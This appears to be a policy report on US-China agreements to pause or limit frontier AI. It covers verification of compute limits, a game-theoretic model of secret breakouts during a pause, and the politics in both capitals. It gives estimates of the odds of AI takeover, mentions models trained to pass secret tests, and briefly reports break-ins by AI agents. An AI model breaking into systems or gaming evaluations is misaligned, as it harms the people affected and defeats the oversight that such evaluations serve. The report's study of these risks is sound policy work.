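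The halt could last for decades. It would end once governments could prevent misuse, a cautious development project under worldwide monitoring was ready to take over, and researchers had solved alignment problems reliably for years and agreed that their methods worked. Scher and colleagues reject Plan A's shortcut of using expert-level AI to solve alignment. They think early systems may be too weak to do this, and systems strong enough may be too dangerous to use.

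### One project for both countries

A joint project would replace rival projects instead of limiting them. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all such work elsewhere, let companies build narrower AI, and share the project's benefits. The proposal deliberately did not address how to get governments to agree.

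Other supporters prefer a project that the United States would lead. In 2025, Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought proposed as a model Intelsat, which Western countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States had more than half of the votes at first, which made the arrangement easy for it to accept. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own network. A similar project might unite American allies, but it would be another competitor in the race unless China had a real share in control.

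Equal control would create different problems. The project would hold the strongest AI in the world, so whoever gained control of its staff or computers would have no rival to stop them. The two countries' best researchers would also learn its methods by working together, and either government could then use that knowledge to start its own project in secret. Unlike Plan A's many developers, a single laboratory would have no competitors able to notice its mistakes. It would also still have to solve alignment. Scher and colleagues mention a joint project as a way to avoid racing, but respond that nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI.

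The Baruch Plan of 1946, an earlier attempt at such limits, failed over unequal starting positions. The United States proposed an international authority to own or control all dangerous nuclear work, but would give up its own bombs only after the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not stop its own project while only the Americans knew how to build them. An American offer to pool AI research from a position of strength would meet the same suspicion unless China received the research at the beginning.

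A joint project may make more sense after a halt than instead of one. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for restarting development. By then, the members would have years of experience checking each other, and nobody would be months from winning.

### Choosing between them

The table compares Plan A and the MIRI draft with MAGIC, the joint project that would most directly end the rivalry. The gains listed for each country are partly inferred from the proposals' terms.

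| | Plan A | MIRI draft agreement | Joint project (MAGIC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | The abilities of new models, and later the growth of compute and industry | Large training runs, unmonitored clusters and research towards superintelligence | All advanced AI development outside the project |
| For how long | From 2029 to about 2040, or longer if alignment remains unsolved | Until development is safe, possibly decades | No fixed end |
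| Who decides | National regulators, and leaders when they disagree | An Executive Council, at first the United States and China | The member states |
| What the United States gains | Time for safety without a secret Chinese dash | The same, and continued use of its better existing models | A say over the only project |
| What China gains | Open research and a larger share of compute | An end to American progress, and an equal seat on the Council | Access to technology that it might not develop first |
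| How it ends | A gradual restart, or the destruction of new data centres if a member cheats | An agreed restart once safety research has proved itself, or a breakout | Safe advanced AI with shared benefits, or a split between the members |

All three depend on forecasts. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* finds evidence of rapid progress toward this, but says much less is known about how much automation would speed up AI progress or how dangerous that would be. Alexander accepts that if AI brings only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything". A permanent halt would then have sacrificed a great deal for nothing. Plan A would have sacrificed less, but it would have exposed both economies to destruction by a foreign power.

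The ranking of the options also depends on how dangerous the default course is. Eli Lifland, one of Plan A's authors, has estimated how several American policies would turn out if the government attempted them from early 2029, and five of the authors gave odds that each would happen. Hamamoto reports the results.

| American policy | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
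|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| Sabotage China's projects and spend the lead on safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| Slow down through regulation at home | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| Leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| Race at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland says he is very unsure of the exact numbers and confident only that Plan A is much better than the others. He puts the chance of an AI takeover under Plan A at 28%, nearly twice Kokotajlo's figure for total catastrophe. His larger assumption is in the last row, which gives racing a three-in-four chance of ending in an AI takeover. Forethought warns that if that risk is only 10%, Plan A could make matters worse, because its collapse in the 2030s might set off a much faster intelligence explosion than would otherwise occur. On Lifland's estimates, Plan A would still be worth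 a 35% chance of collapse. The table has no figures for an indefinite halt, although a member of the Plan A team wrote in the discussion of the announcement that a halt might be even better than Plan A.

The plan is worth considering even though Kokotajlo and his coauthors give it low odds. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still good to recommend the right policy to an audience that probably won't listen, and Lawfare reports that he has already revised his estimate of the odds. He also told Rodriguez and Cox that he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. One rule might reserve 80% of a company's compute for serving customers, leaving 20% for research. He expects even this first step to slow both countries, because Chinese developers build on American advances.

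Scher and colleagues also propose reaching a halt in stages, from exchanges of information to binding limits. Their plan and Plan A would both need a list of the world's AI chips early, whichever limits came later. Washington and Beijing could start compiling the list before they agreed about superintelligence, but each would have to believe what the other reported.

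## Verifying the limits and how long they can hold

A list of the world's AI chips is useful only if each government can check the other's entries. They would also have to check what the listed chips are doing and search for unlisted ones. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, that a government that cheats needs to get past only the weakest check. Perfect inspection of every declared data centre would achieve little if a government could hide another one big enough to train a frontier model.

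The table lists the ways the United States and China could verify a ban on training runs above a certain size, roughly in the order they would use them.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Where owners say their chips are, and what the chips do | Whatever an owner leaves out or lies about | Proposed, and possible with existing records |
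| Counting chips against production | Chips that left a factory but never reached a registered site | Chips sold before tracking began | Rough public counts exist; tracking every chip is a proposal |
| Satellite images | Data centres above about 10 megawatts | Smaller sites, and large ones in disguise | Exists |
| Electricity records | Large, constant power use | Sites that resemble other heavy users | Records exist; sharing them with a rival is a proposal |
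| Inspectors and cameras | Undeclared equipment, tampering, and chips that should be off | What a running program does | Exists for nuclear and chemical sites; proposed for AI |
| Power and network sensors on chips | Work that doesn't match the declaration | Programs that imitate permitted work | Proposed, with research still to do |
| Security features inside chips | Which program ran on which data | Tampering by the supplier or by expert hackers | Exists commercially; tested in a small pilot |
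| Interviews and whistleblowers | Projects that many people know about | Small, loyal teams | Exists in other fields; quick to set up |
| Intelligence | Potentially any breach | Whatever the spies don't find | Exists |

### Declaring and counting chips

Baker and colleagues describe a scheme in which companies would declare how many chips they own and where they are. For each large job, companies would also declare the code, the data and the resulting model, encrypted so that no rival could copy them. The scheme covers only jobs that use thousands of chips for several months, so most ordinary research would be exempt.

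Officials could then compare the number of chips declared with the number that factories have made. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study for the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) say they think this would work well for new chips because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells extreme-ultraviolet chipmaking machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and governments could halt production at any factory that refused inspection.

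Huawei's chips are made in Chinese factories, so American officials would need inspectors there as well as records from TSMC. Secret factories are a smaller worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory able to make frontier chips would be too large and complex to build unnoticed.

Chips already in use are harder to count. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in its data to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect officials could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million untraced, or 5% of the total. In Plan A, each government can hide no more than about 1%, but even that would be about 200,000 of today's chips.

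Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where it is. Epoch has traced only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, although it looked just for large sites and used public sources. Governments would do much better because they could demand delivery records. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A says that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that owners could declare. That makes a fairly complete list possible, but a government that wanted to cheat would choose which sites to leave off.

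### Searching for undeclared data centres

A data centre can be detected mainly by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how this changes with size, counting chips in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

| Chips | Power | What a satellite could photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant beside an unusually small building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on a hospital or hotel |
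| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

In one test, a program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures, but they need permission to fly over the country, and they still photograph only the outside of a building.

Electricity records have a similar limit. A data centre uses about the same power day and night, unlike most offices and shops, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. There are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, among millions of businesses that use as much power. The inspectors would also depend on the suspected country's power companies to provide honest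 records.

These figures are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. If a government does try to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a secret data centre of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though they think the larger one would be difficult to conceal. Their 10,000-chip threshold comes from a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may well do better. Satellites couldn't detect breaches of the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100s outside monitored sites, so enforcing it would depend on chip records and informants.

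Better algorithms would also make hidden sites more dangerous over time. If the computing needed for a given model keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take 10,000 in 2.1 years and 1,000 in 4.2. A project that is difficult to hide today would be nearly invisible before a five-year pause ended. Limits on research would slow this, but Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could indefinitely prevent AI from reaching a given level. They would use verification to gain time to build defences.

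### Confirming what a cluster is computing

The easiest thing to verify about a chip is that it is off. Inspectors can cut the power to a whole building and watch it with cameras, without knowing anything about the software. A complete shutdown would also cut off every hospital and company that uses the data centre, and Koopmanschap and Barten treat it as the last resort when other checks leave doubt.

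If the chips keep running, inspectors have to tell permitted work from forbidden work. They could try to do this from outside by measuring power use and network traffic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart, suggests giving inspectors temporary access to the code so they know which program they are measuring. They could then train a classifier, a program that sorts new measurements by type, and use it in other data centres. Scher and Thiergart aren't sure this would work between rival states. A government that knew how the classifier worked could alter a forbidden job to resemble a permitted one.

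A stronger check is to repeat some of the work. The data centre keeps records of each job, inspectors choose parts of the job at random, and a trusted computer runs those parts again to see whether the results match the records. Meters on the chips show whether the declared jobs account for all the computing the data centre did.

Small errors in this accounting could hide a prohibited training run. Running at half their top speed, 10,000 H100s perform about $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ operations in 30 days. If inspectors can account for 95% of those operations, the remaining 5% comes to $6.5 \times 10^{23}$, or 65 times the threshold at which the MIRI draft requires approval for a training run. After two months, the unaccounted-for operations would be enough for a run above the draft's outright limit of $10^{24}$.

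Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the University of Oxford, describe how a country could prove what it computed without showing its rival the code. The method relies on cryptographic commitments, short strings that identify a file without revealing it. It would work like this:

1. Hardware in the data centre produces a commitment for the code, data and model used in each job.
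2. Later, the owner sends the files to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the files match the commitments, so the owner can't substitute harmless ones.
4. The computers test the files against the agreed rules, report whether they comply and release nothing else.

The tests would stay secret too. A test for knowledge of biological weapons could teach somebody to make them, and a developer that knew the questions could train a model just to pass.

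The commitments could come from security features inside the chips or from separate devices on the network. Some Nvidia and Huawei chips already support confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. The non-profit OpenMined has tested this in a small pilot with UK AISI and Anthropic. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks companies and regulators could use the same approach widely today. But confidential computing was designed for commercial customers, and he would not rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it.

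Separate devices may suit rivals better than new features built into the chips. Older factories could make the devices, perhaps with engineers from both countries present, whereas nobody can inspect the whole of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take only several months to design, build and install, while new chip features would take years to reach most data centres. They admit that nobody knows how costly or difficult it would be to use the devices on a large scale. Baker and colleagues are more cautious and expect that cheats could get around both kinds of hardware until researchers make substantial progress.

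Harack and colleagues judge that rules on what data centres compute can't be verified today but would be verifiable after five years of serious effort. In April 2026 Harack still expected a complete system to need a few more years of work. Governments that signed a deal in 2027 would therefore have to begin with crude rules, such as a halt to all training, or accept much more doubt. The prospects are worse for AI in weapons. The Oxford report expects verification there to improve only from "very limited" to "limited", so the promise to keep humans involved in major military action would still rest mostly on trust.

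### Interviews, whistleblowers and spies

Research is harder to monitor than data centres because it needs little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s' worth of compute for about half of the new algorithms in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need more chips, which makes them easier to detect.

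Scher lists 28 ways to check limits on research, many of which rely on people. Governments could pay whistleblowers and offer asylum to their families. The US financial regulator gives people who report fraud 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An engineer who reported a secret military project would risk much more than a banker who reports fraud, especially in China, so money alone may not be enough.

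Inspectors could also work full-time at AI companies, as American regulators have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff, and it lets member countries demand a short-notice inspection of any site in a member country. No country has ever demanded one, which suggests that an inspection right can be too politically risky to use. Polygraphs would add little at present because scientists have not established that they work for screening.

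Baker and colleagues think these methods could start sooner than any new hardware, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. They will also weaken as AI takes over research, because a secret project will have fewer employees who could inform on it. Scher sees one advantage in this change, because monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

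Intelligence agencies can look for a breach without permission. Arms treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START allowed each side to monitor the other by satellite and other technical means, and prohibited interference with that monitoring. An AI agreement could include the same rule. But an agency that learns of a secret data centre from a spy may be unable to prove it to other countries without exposing the spy, and the accused government will deny it.

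### When proof of compliance is dangerous

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan summarises a 2020 argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. The problem is worst when any access that is enough to reassure one country would endanger the other.

American inspectors looking for undeclared chips in a Chinese data centre would learn where its electricity comes in, how its cooling works and perhaps which military projects it serves. That knowledge would help American forces disable the data centre in a war. China could keep the inspectors out of the sensitive rooms, but then they couldn't tell whether those rooms held undeclared chips. The United States would face the same problem with Chinese inspectors.

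Some of this information is less sensitive than it seems. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, even though the locations were useful for planning an attack. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from military equipment, so that visits to the data centres reveal nothing about the equipment. They also suggest research into data centres in containers, which inspectors could check before an army moved them to a secret place.

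Software can replace some human inspectors and reduce the danger further. Inspectors can remember whatever they see in a room, but both governments can read a checking program in advance and confirm that it sends out only the agreed result. They would still have to trust the machine it runs on. Chinese officials already fear backdoors in American chips, and the Pentagon would be unlikely to trust checks run on Huawei chips. That is a strong reason to prefer simple devices that both countries can take apart.

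Plan A deliberately puts new data centres within reach of the rival's forces. A government that expected war over Taiwan would be reluctant to accept this, however well the inspections worked.

### The odds for a secret project

The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project would have less than a 10% chance of winning in its Plan A scenario, and concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile. The secret project would have to stay undetected and also progress fast enough to matter. If each had an independent 30% chance, for instance, the chance of both would be 9%.

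A reader of the announcement disagreed, arguing that China would gain from signing and cheating even if its secret project failed, because the agreement would slow American progress. But China would also get that benefit by signing and complying. Cheating adds only the chance of a secret victory and the risk of being caught, so the choice depends on the punishment. If it were mild, even a 10% chance of victory might be tempting. Most governments would not accept a nearly one in ten chance that a rival wins permanent dominance, even if those odds are too low to make cheating sensible for the rival.

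Plan A also argues that a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. This is convincing while the permitted level of AI keeps rising and the legal data centres keep growing. It is less convincing for the pause from 2035 to 2040, when a secret project would only have to overtake legal AI that had stopped improving, and would have years of published research to help it.

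Another reader expected new analogue hardware to run today's best models on about 20 watts, and expected such technology to start spreading between 2030 and 2035. That forecast is speculative, but if it is right, inspectors who counted only today's kinds of chips would miss the new hardware.

### Gan's clock

A secret project can still succeed if inspectors discover it too late. Gan's model shows how the response window, the time left to act on a breakout, could shrink during a pause.

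The model has a leader and a follower who is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research, at speed $a$, and through diffusion, which closes a fixed share $\delta$ of the gap $G$ each month. If the leader stops and the follower doesn't, the follower catches up in

$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

months in the simplest version. As the gap closes, there is less left to copy, so the follower slows down and needs 12 months to make up a six-month lag. Gan took both of those figures from the AI Futures Project and calculated how much diffusion they imply. In his full model, it supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

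Now suppose that both countries pause and the follower later restarts in secret. The gap between them is unchanged, but compute has doubled every six months, so the follower has more to use. Gan assumes that four times the compute makes research twice as fast. A follower that secretly restarted in month 12 of the pause would therefore catch up in 8.61 months. Inspectors who took ten months to notice a restart would have been quick enough at the start of the pause, but not in month 12.

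Gan then asks how much monitoring would make cheating unattractive. He values continued cooperation at 2.5 for each country, a successful secret advance at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. If inspectors detect cheating at a rate of $m$ per month, they miss it throughout a window of $w$ months with probability $e^{-mw}$. A country caught cheating ends up in an open race, so it does better to comply if

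$$1.0 + 2.2\,e^{-mw} \le 2.5, \quad\text{which requires}\quad m \ge \frac{0.383}{w}.$$

Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by $27m$, and neither will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so $m$ can be at most 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least $0.383/0.0556 \approx 6.89$ months.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Monitoring needed ($m$) | Value of cooperating after paying for it |
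|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time passes 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the governments would rather race than pay for the inspections.

In this model, 68% of secret advances would succeed even with just enough monitoring to make cheating unprofitable. To limit that share to 10% at the start of the pause, each country would have to spend more than three times what it gains by cooperating.

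### What moves the date

Gan varied the conditions to find out when cooperation would stop being supportable.

| Condition | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors check it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never begins |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
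| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader, with no diffusion | Never begins |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

Matched safety research makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable. In Gan's example, it lowers the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10% to 6.8%. Cheating then becomes less tempting, and each government will pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is long enough.

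If monitoring costs half as much, a window of 3.45 months is enough, and Gan's 36-month pause can hold almost to its planned end. After month 31.8, a cheater would no longer have time to catch up before the leader restarted anyway. If monitoring costs twice as much, the window has to be nearly 14 months, longer than the 12 available on the first day.

All of these dates depend on assumptions. Gan did not estimate the value of winning or the cost of monitoring from evidence, and he writes that "the clock comes from the physics; the date comes from chosen inputs". The part he calls physics is also a scenario, with invented growth rates and a lag and catch-up time taken from the AI Futures Project's judgments. The more dependable result is that a secret advance gets faster if the cheating side's compute keeps growing.

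Gan also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is decisive. In his main scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists. Such a breakout would be worth attempting only if the follower could use its temporary lead, for instance to launch a cyberattack or make a threat.

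The leader's threat to restart can also fail if racing is too dangerous. The calculation above assumes milder risks than Gan's own simulation of the two countries, in which a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. A leader that believed this would rather let the cheating continue than join the race, so no amount of monitoring could deter it. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, but cooperation can then be sustained only until month 10.4. The fear of catastrophe that some people hope will hold an agreement together therefore also makes cheating harder to punish.

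### Plan A's five years

Plan A's pause is meant to last 60 months, more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. The comparison is inexact because Plan A would change several of Gan's assumptions.

By 2035, Plan A would have shared research widely and let other developers catch up, so Gan's case of two equal countries fits better than a leader and a follower. Compute would grow more slowly than he assumes. By Forethought's reading of the plan, it would grow about a hundredfold between 2033 and 2040, which means doubling roughly every 12.6 months instead of every six. For equal countries, Gan gives the last supportable month as

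$$d = \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{e^{\gamma\Delta}-1}{e^{\gamma w}-1},$$

where $\gamma$ is the growth rate of research capacity, $\Delta$ is the lead that would be decisive and $w$ is the shortest window that still allows an agreement. With Plan A's slower growth, a decisive lead of 12 months and Gan's other inputs, cooperation would last about 23 months. It would last about 50 months if monitoring cost half as much, and the full five years if it cost a quarter as much. These results are rough, and probably too generous, because Plan A pauses at a higher level of AI than Gan does, and more capable AI would speed up a secret project.

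Monitoring might well be that cheap. At the start of Gan's pause, monitoring uses up 57% of what each country gains from cooperating. Rodriguez and Cox report much lower costs for Plan A, with single-digit billions of dollars for the first hardware and perhaps 0.1% to 1% added to the cost of each new data centre. If they are right, the cost of monitoring would not end the pause. But neither figure includes the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe, and a government might pay for the equipment and still refuse to let its rival's inspectors in.

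Tracking new chips could matter even more than cheap monitoring. In Gan's analysis, the time a cheat needs shrinks because it has more compute each month. If inspectors followed every new chip to a registered site, a hidden data centre could not grow in this way, and the time it needed would stay roughly the same, apart from any progress in algorithms. The growing danger would then come from a government that suddenly used its declared data centres for forbidden work. Sensors or inspectors should notice that quickly, but the other government would have less time to respond each year.

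Gan suggests tightening the standard for detection as a pause goes on. In his main example, the time allowed for detecting a breakout and responding to it would have to fall from 12 months to less than six by the end of the second year. Negotiators could also agree to stop compute from growing. The follower would then need more than 12 months to catch up, and that time would not fall as the pause went on. This strengthens Forethought's case for holding back new data centres.

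## Getting both governments to agree and keep to it

Inspectors can check compliance only after both governments have signed an agreement, and only while both want to keep it. So far Washington and Beijing have agreed on a warning line and some general phrases. The obstacles to a stronger agreement are mostly political, and several arise within one country rather than between the two.

### Suspicion

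Chinese officials have reasons to see an American offer of limits as a trap. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3*, a podcast recorded in 2026 after two weeks in China, Nathan Labenz points to what the Chinese call the century of humiliation, when stronger foreign powers repeatedly defeated their country. That history taught the Chinese that falling behind in technology is dangerous, so American chip controls and talk of winning alarm them. Limits that took effect while American models were ahead would look like another way to keep China behind. Anthropic sponsors the podcast, though Labenz is more sceptical of the chip controls than Anthropic is.

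American officials doubt that China would keep its word. On a Council on Foreign Relations podcast in June, Sebastian Mallaby said that people who served under Biden usually argue that China cheats, sends junior people to negotiate, and associates technology with its escape from poverty rather than with catastrophe. Mallaby thinks this is a caricature, because people he met in China did talk about safety, though he acknowledges he was there for only eight days. He adds that the United States built the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons in the era of Khrushchev, who was also difficult to deal with.

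One day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent gave Beijing a new reason for distrust by telling CNBC that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). He did not mention the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's agents and Anthropic's models. If the American in charge of the dialogue describes the danger as Chinese, Beijing will expect rules aimed at China.

The best remedy on offer is a narrow dialogue on how to test models for extreme risks. Singer (2026) recommends it in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, written for the Carnegie Endowment before the May summit. He thinks this has become possible because China now takes those risks more seriously. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, has developed its own tests for them, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said that its results were similar to his company's. The two sides could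 compare how they organise red teams, the testers who try to make a model misbehave, without sharing specialist knowledge of biology or prompts that draw out sensitive data.

Agreeing on how to measure a danger doesn't show that either government would hold back a model that failed the test. Labenz suggests that Washington could act alone by stating that its chip rules don't restrict joint research on AI safety, which he thinks they have discouraged. Washington would give up almost nothing by clarifying this, but the controls that Beijing actually objects to would remain.

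### Linkage and "chips for safety"

AI talks get caught up in other disputes partly because trade negotiators handle both, and partly because each government uses whatever leverage it has. In July 2024, two months after the Geneva meeting on AI, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. In October 2025, it imposed sweeping controls on rare earths after the United States expanded its export blacklist, and the two governments suspended both measures about three weeks later. Either government could withhold cooperation on AI safety in the same way.

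The Geneva talks suffered because AI risks were linked to other disputes. According to Singer, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted to get export controls lifted.

Some people favor a "chips for safety" bargain, in which the United States would ease its controls on advanced chips and China would commit to stronger safety measures. Singer says Washington should reject this in 2026, as it did in 2024. He also calls a grand bargain to relax the whole AI competition "neither realistic nor desirable". He doesn't argue the point at length, but the rest of his essay suggests a reason. If China has its own interest in preventing AI catastrophes, Washington doesn't have to make concessions on chips to get its cooperation. Concessions might even do harm, since they would reward Beijing for holding back precautions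 it would otherwise have taken. China could also drop its safety commitments after receiving chips that the United States couldn't take back.

Mallaby would give up "a little bit" of the chip controls in return for China's help in stopping dangerous open-weight models from reaching criminals. How much he would give up depends on his belief that the first country to reach superintelligence will not win as a result, because companies and armies take years to put a new model to use. Someone who expects a decisive lead will value the chips far more than he does.

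Labenz proposes a wider exchange, in which the United States would supply chips and perhaps some chipmaking knowledge in return for Chinese expertise in solar power, batteries and robots. He fears that if the two countries' technologies diverge, neither will be able to judge what the other can do. The exchange might reduce the danger of miscalculation, but the United States would give up part of its lead in return for expertise unrelated to safety.

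Washington may have less to offer than the argument assumes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, compared with the 1.12 million frontier chips that Epoch AI attributes to China. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted shipments of the H200, which Beijing was avoiding anyway. In a trade, China would presumably want much better chips, or the machines to make them.

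Congress is trying to limit the president's power to offer China advanced chips in negotiations. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes the AI OVERWATCH Act, which a House committee approved 42 to 2 in January. As introduced, the act would give Congress 30 days to block certain chip licences by joint resolution. The president could veto the resolution, so he would keep most of his freedom to bargain. A newer version, which lawmakers want to add to the annual defence bill, would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. If that version passes, any president would need Congress's approval to offer those chips.

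Under a safer version of the bargain, Chinese companies would rent computing power in data centres outside China, so that Washington could end access if Beijing broke its promise. Beijing would probably refuse to depend on this arrangement for the same reason. Singer's case is strong for incident reports and testing, where China gains from the cooperation itself, but weaker for limits on open-weight models, which would hurt Chinese companies considerably and for which Beijing may well want something in return.

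### Politics in Washington

Trump's statements about AI rules seem to contradict each other. In Shenzhen he spoke against "globalist" regulation, and El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reports that he has also ruled out federal regulation at home. After the summit he told Fox News, according to Frudd, that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". These positions are compatible if he objects to international bodies and to anything that slows growth, but will accept a rule that he negotiated himself and that does little economic harm. That would leave room for a warning line or a military pledge, but very little for a limit on frontier development.

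The pressure on him is growing. In November, Democrats won the Senate by 56 seats to 44 and took at least 259 of the 435 House seats. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) cites a September poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, as the researchers define it. A new group called Irreplaceable is spending at least a million dollars on a campaign to halt all frontier development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. VOA quoted a post in which Representative Yassamin Ansari similarly called for an urgent pause.

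The obstacle is finding enough votes in Congress to override a veto. Trump can veto any bill until January 2029, and overriding him takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member is present. At least 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join every Democrat. Some Republicans want rules. Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican congressman who lost his seat in November, argues in CBS News' *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"* that the country needs guardrails. But he thinks American guardrails would fail if China didn't adopt them too.

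Many of the lawmakers who want AI safety laws also want tighter chip controls, and the November scandal over Nvidia strengthened both causes. The new Congress could therefore make American companies safer while making a deal with Beijing harder. It could help diplomacy most by passing domestic rules that don't wait for China, because Beijing would then see the United States restrict its own companies first. Fitzpatrick's objection is the weakness of this approach, and Trump's veto is a larger one.

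### Politics in Beijing

Xi does not face elections, but he has promised growth. The Chinese press dismissed Amodei's proposed slowdown as an attempt to curb the country's development, while Xi keeps calling for human control of AI. Beijing can hold both positions because its idea of control covers how people build and use AI, but not how fast it should improve. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi called for shared rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In the same speech he criticised the overstretching of national security, a complaint Chinese leaders often make about export controls.

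The two governments have more room to agree here than the rhetoric suggests. China's AI Plus targets aim to get AI into factories, hospitals and offices, and existing models could be enough for much of that. A limit on the next frontier model would therefore threaten those targets less than a shortage of chips or a ban on open-weight models would. Beijing might accept an agreement that avoided the word "slowdown" and set conditions, such as agreed tests that a stronger model must pass before its developer can release it. The weakness of such an agreement is that each government could decide for itself that its models had passed.

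Xi's public statements also have practical effects. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie, who annotated the speech, explains that a speech by Xi gives everyone below him "something to cite". An official who wants stricter testing can quote him on human control, while one who wants faster growth can quote the five-year plan.

### Who would carry out a promise

A government can keep an agreement only to the extent that its officials can control companies and armies. Beijing hasn't said which bodies would carry out an agreement with Washington, so the Chinese entries in this table are based on each body's existing duties.

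| Task | United States | China | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiating | Treasury, under Bessent | Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the Foreign Ministry | Lead negotiators who don't also handle trade |
| Testing models | CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Cyberspace Administration, with help from institutes such as Shanghai AI Lab | Tests that both countries accept |
| Stopping a dangerous model | No agency with a clear general power | Cyberspace Administration, for services offered to the public | Rules for models that a company uses only internally |
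| Keeping humans in military decisions | Pentagon | Central Military Commission | A published definition of human control |

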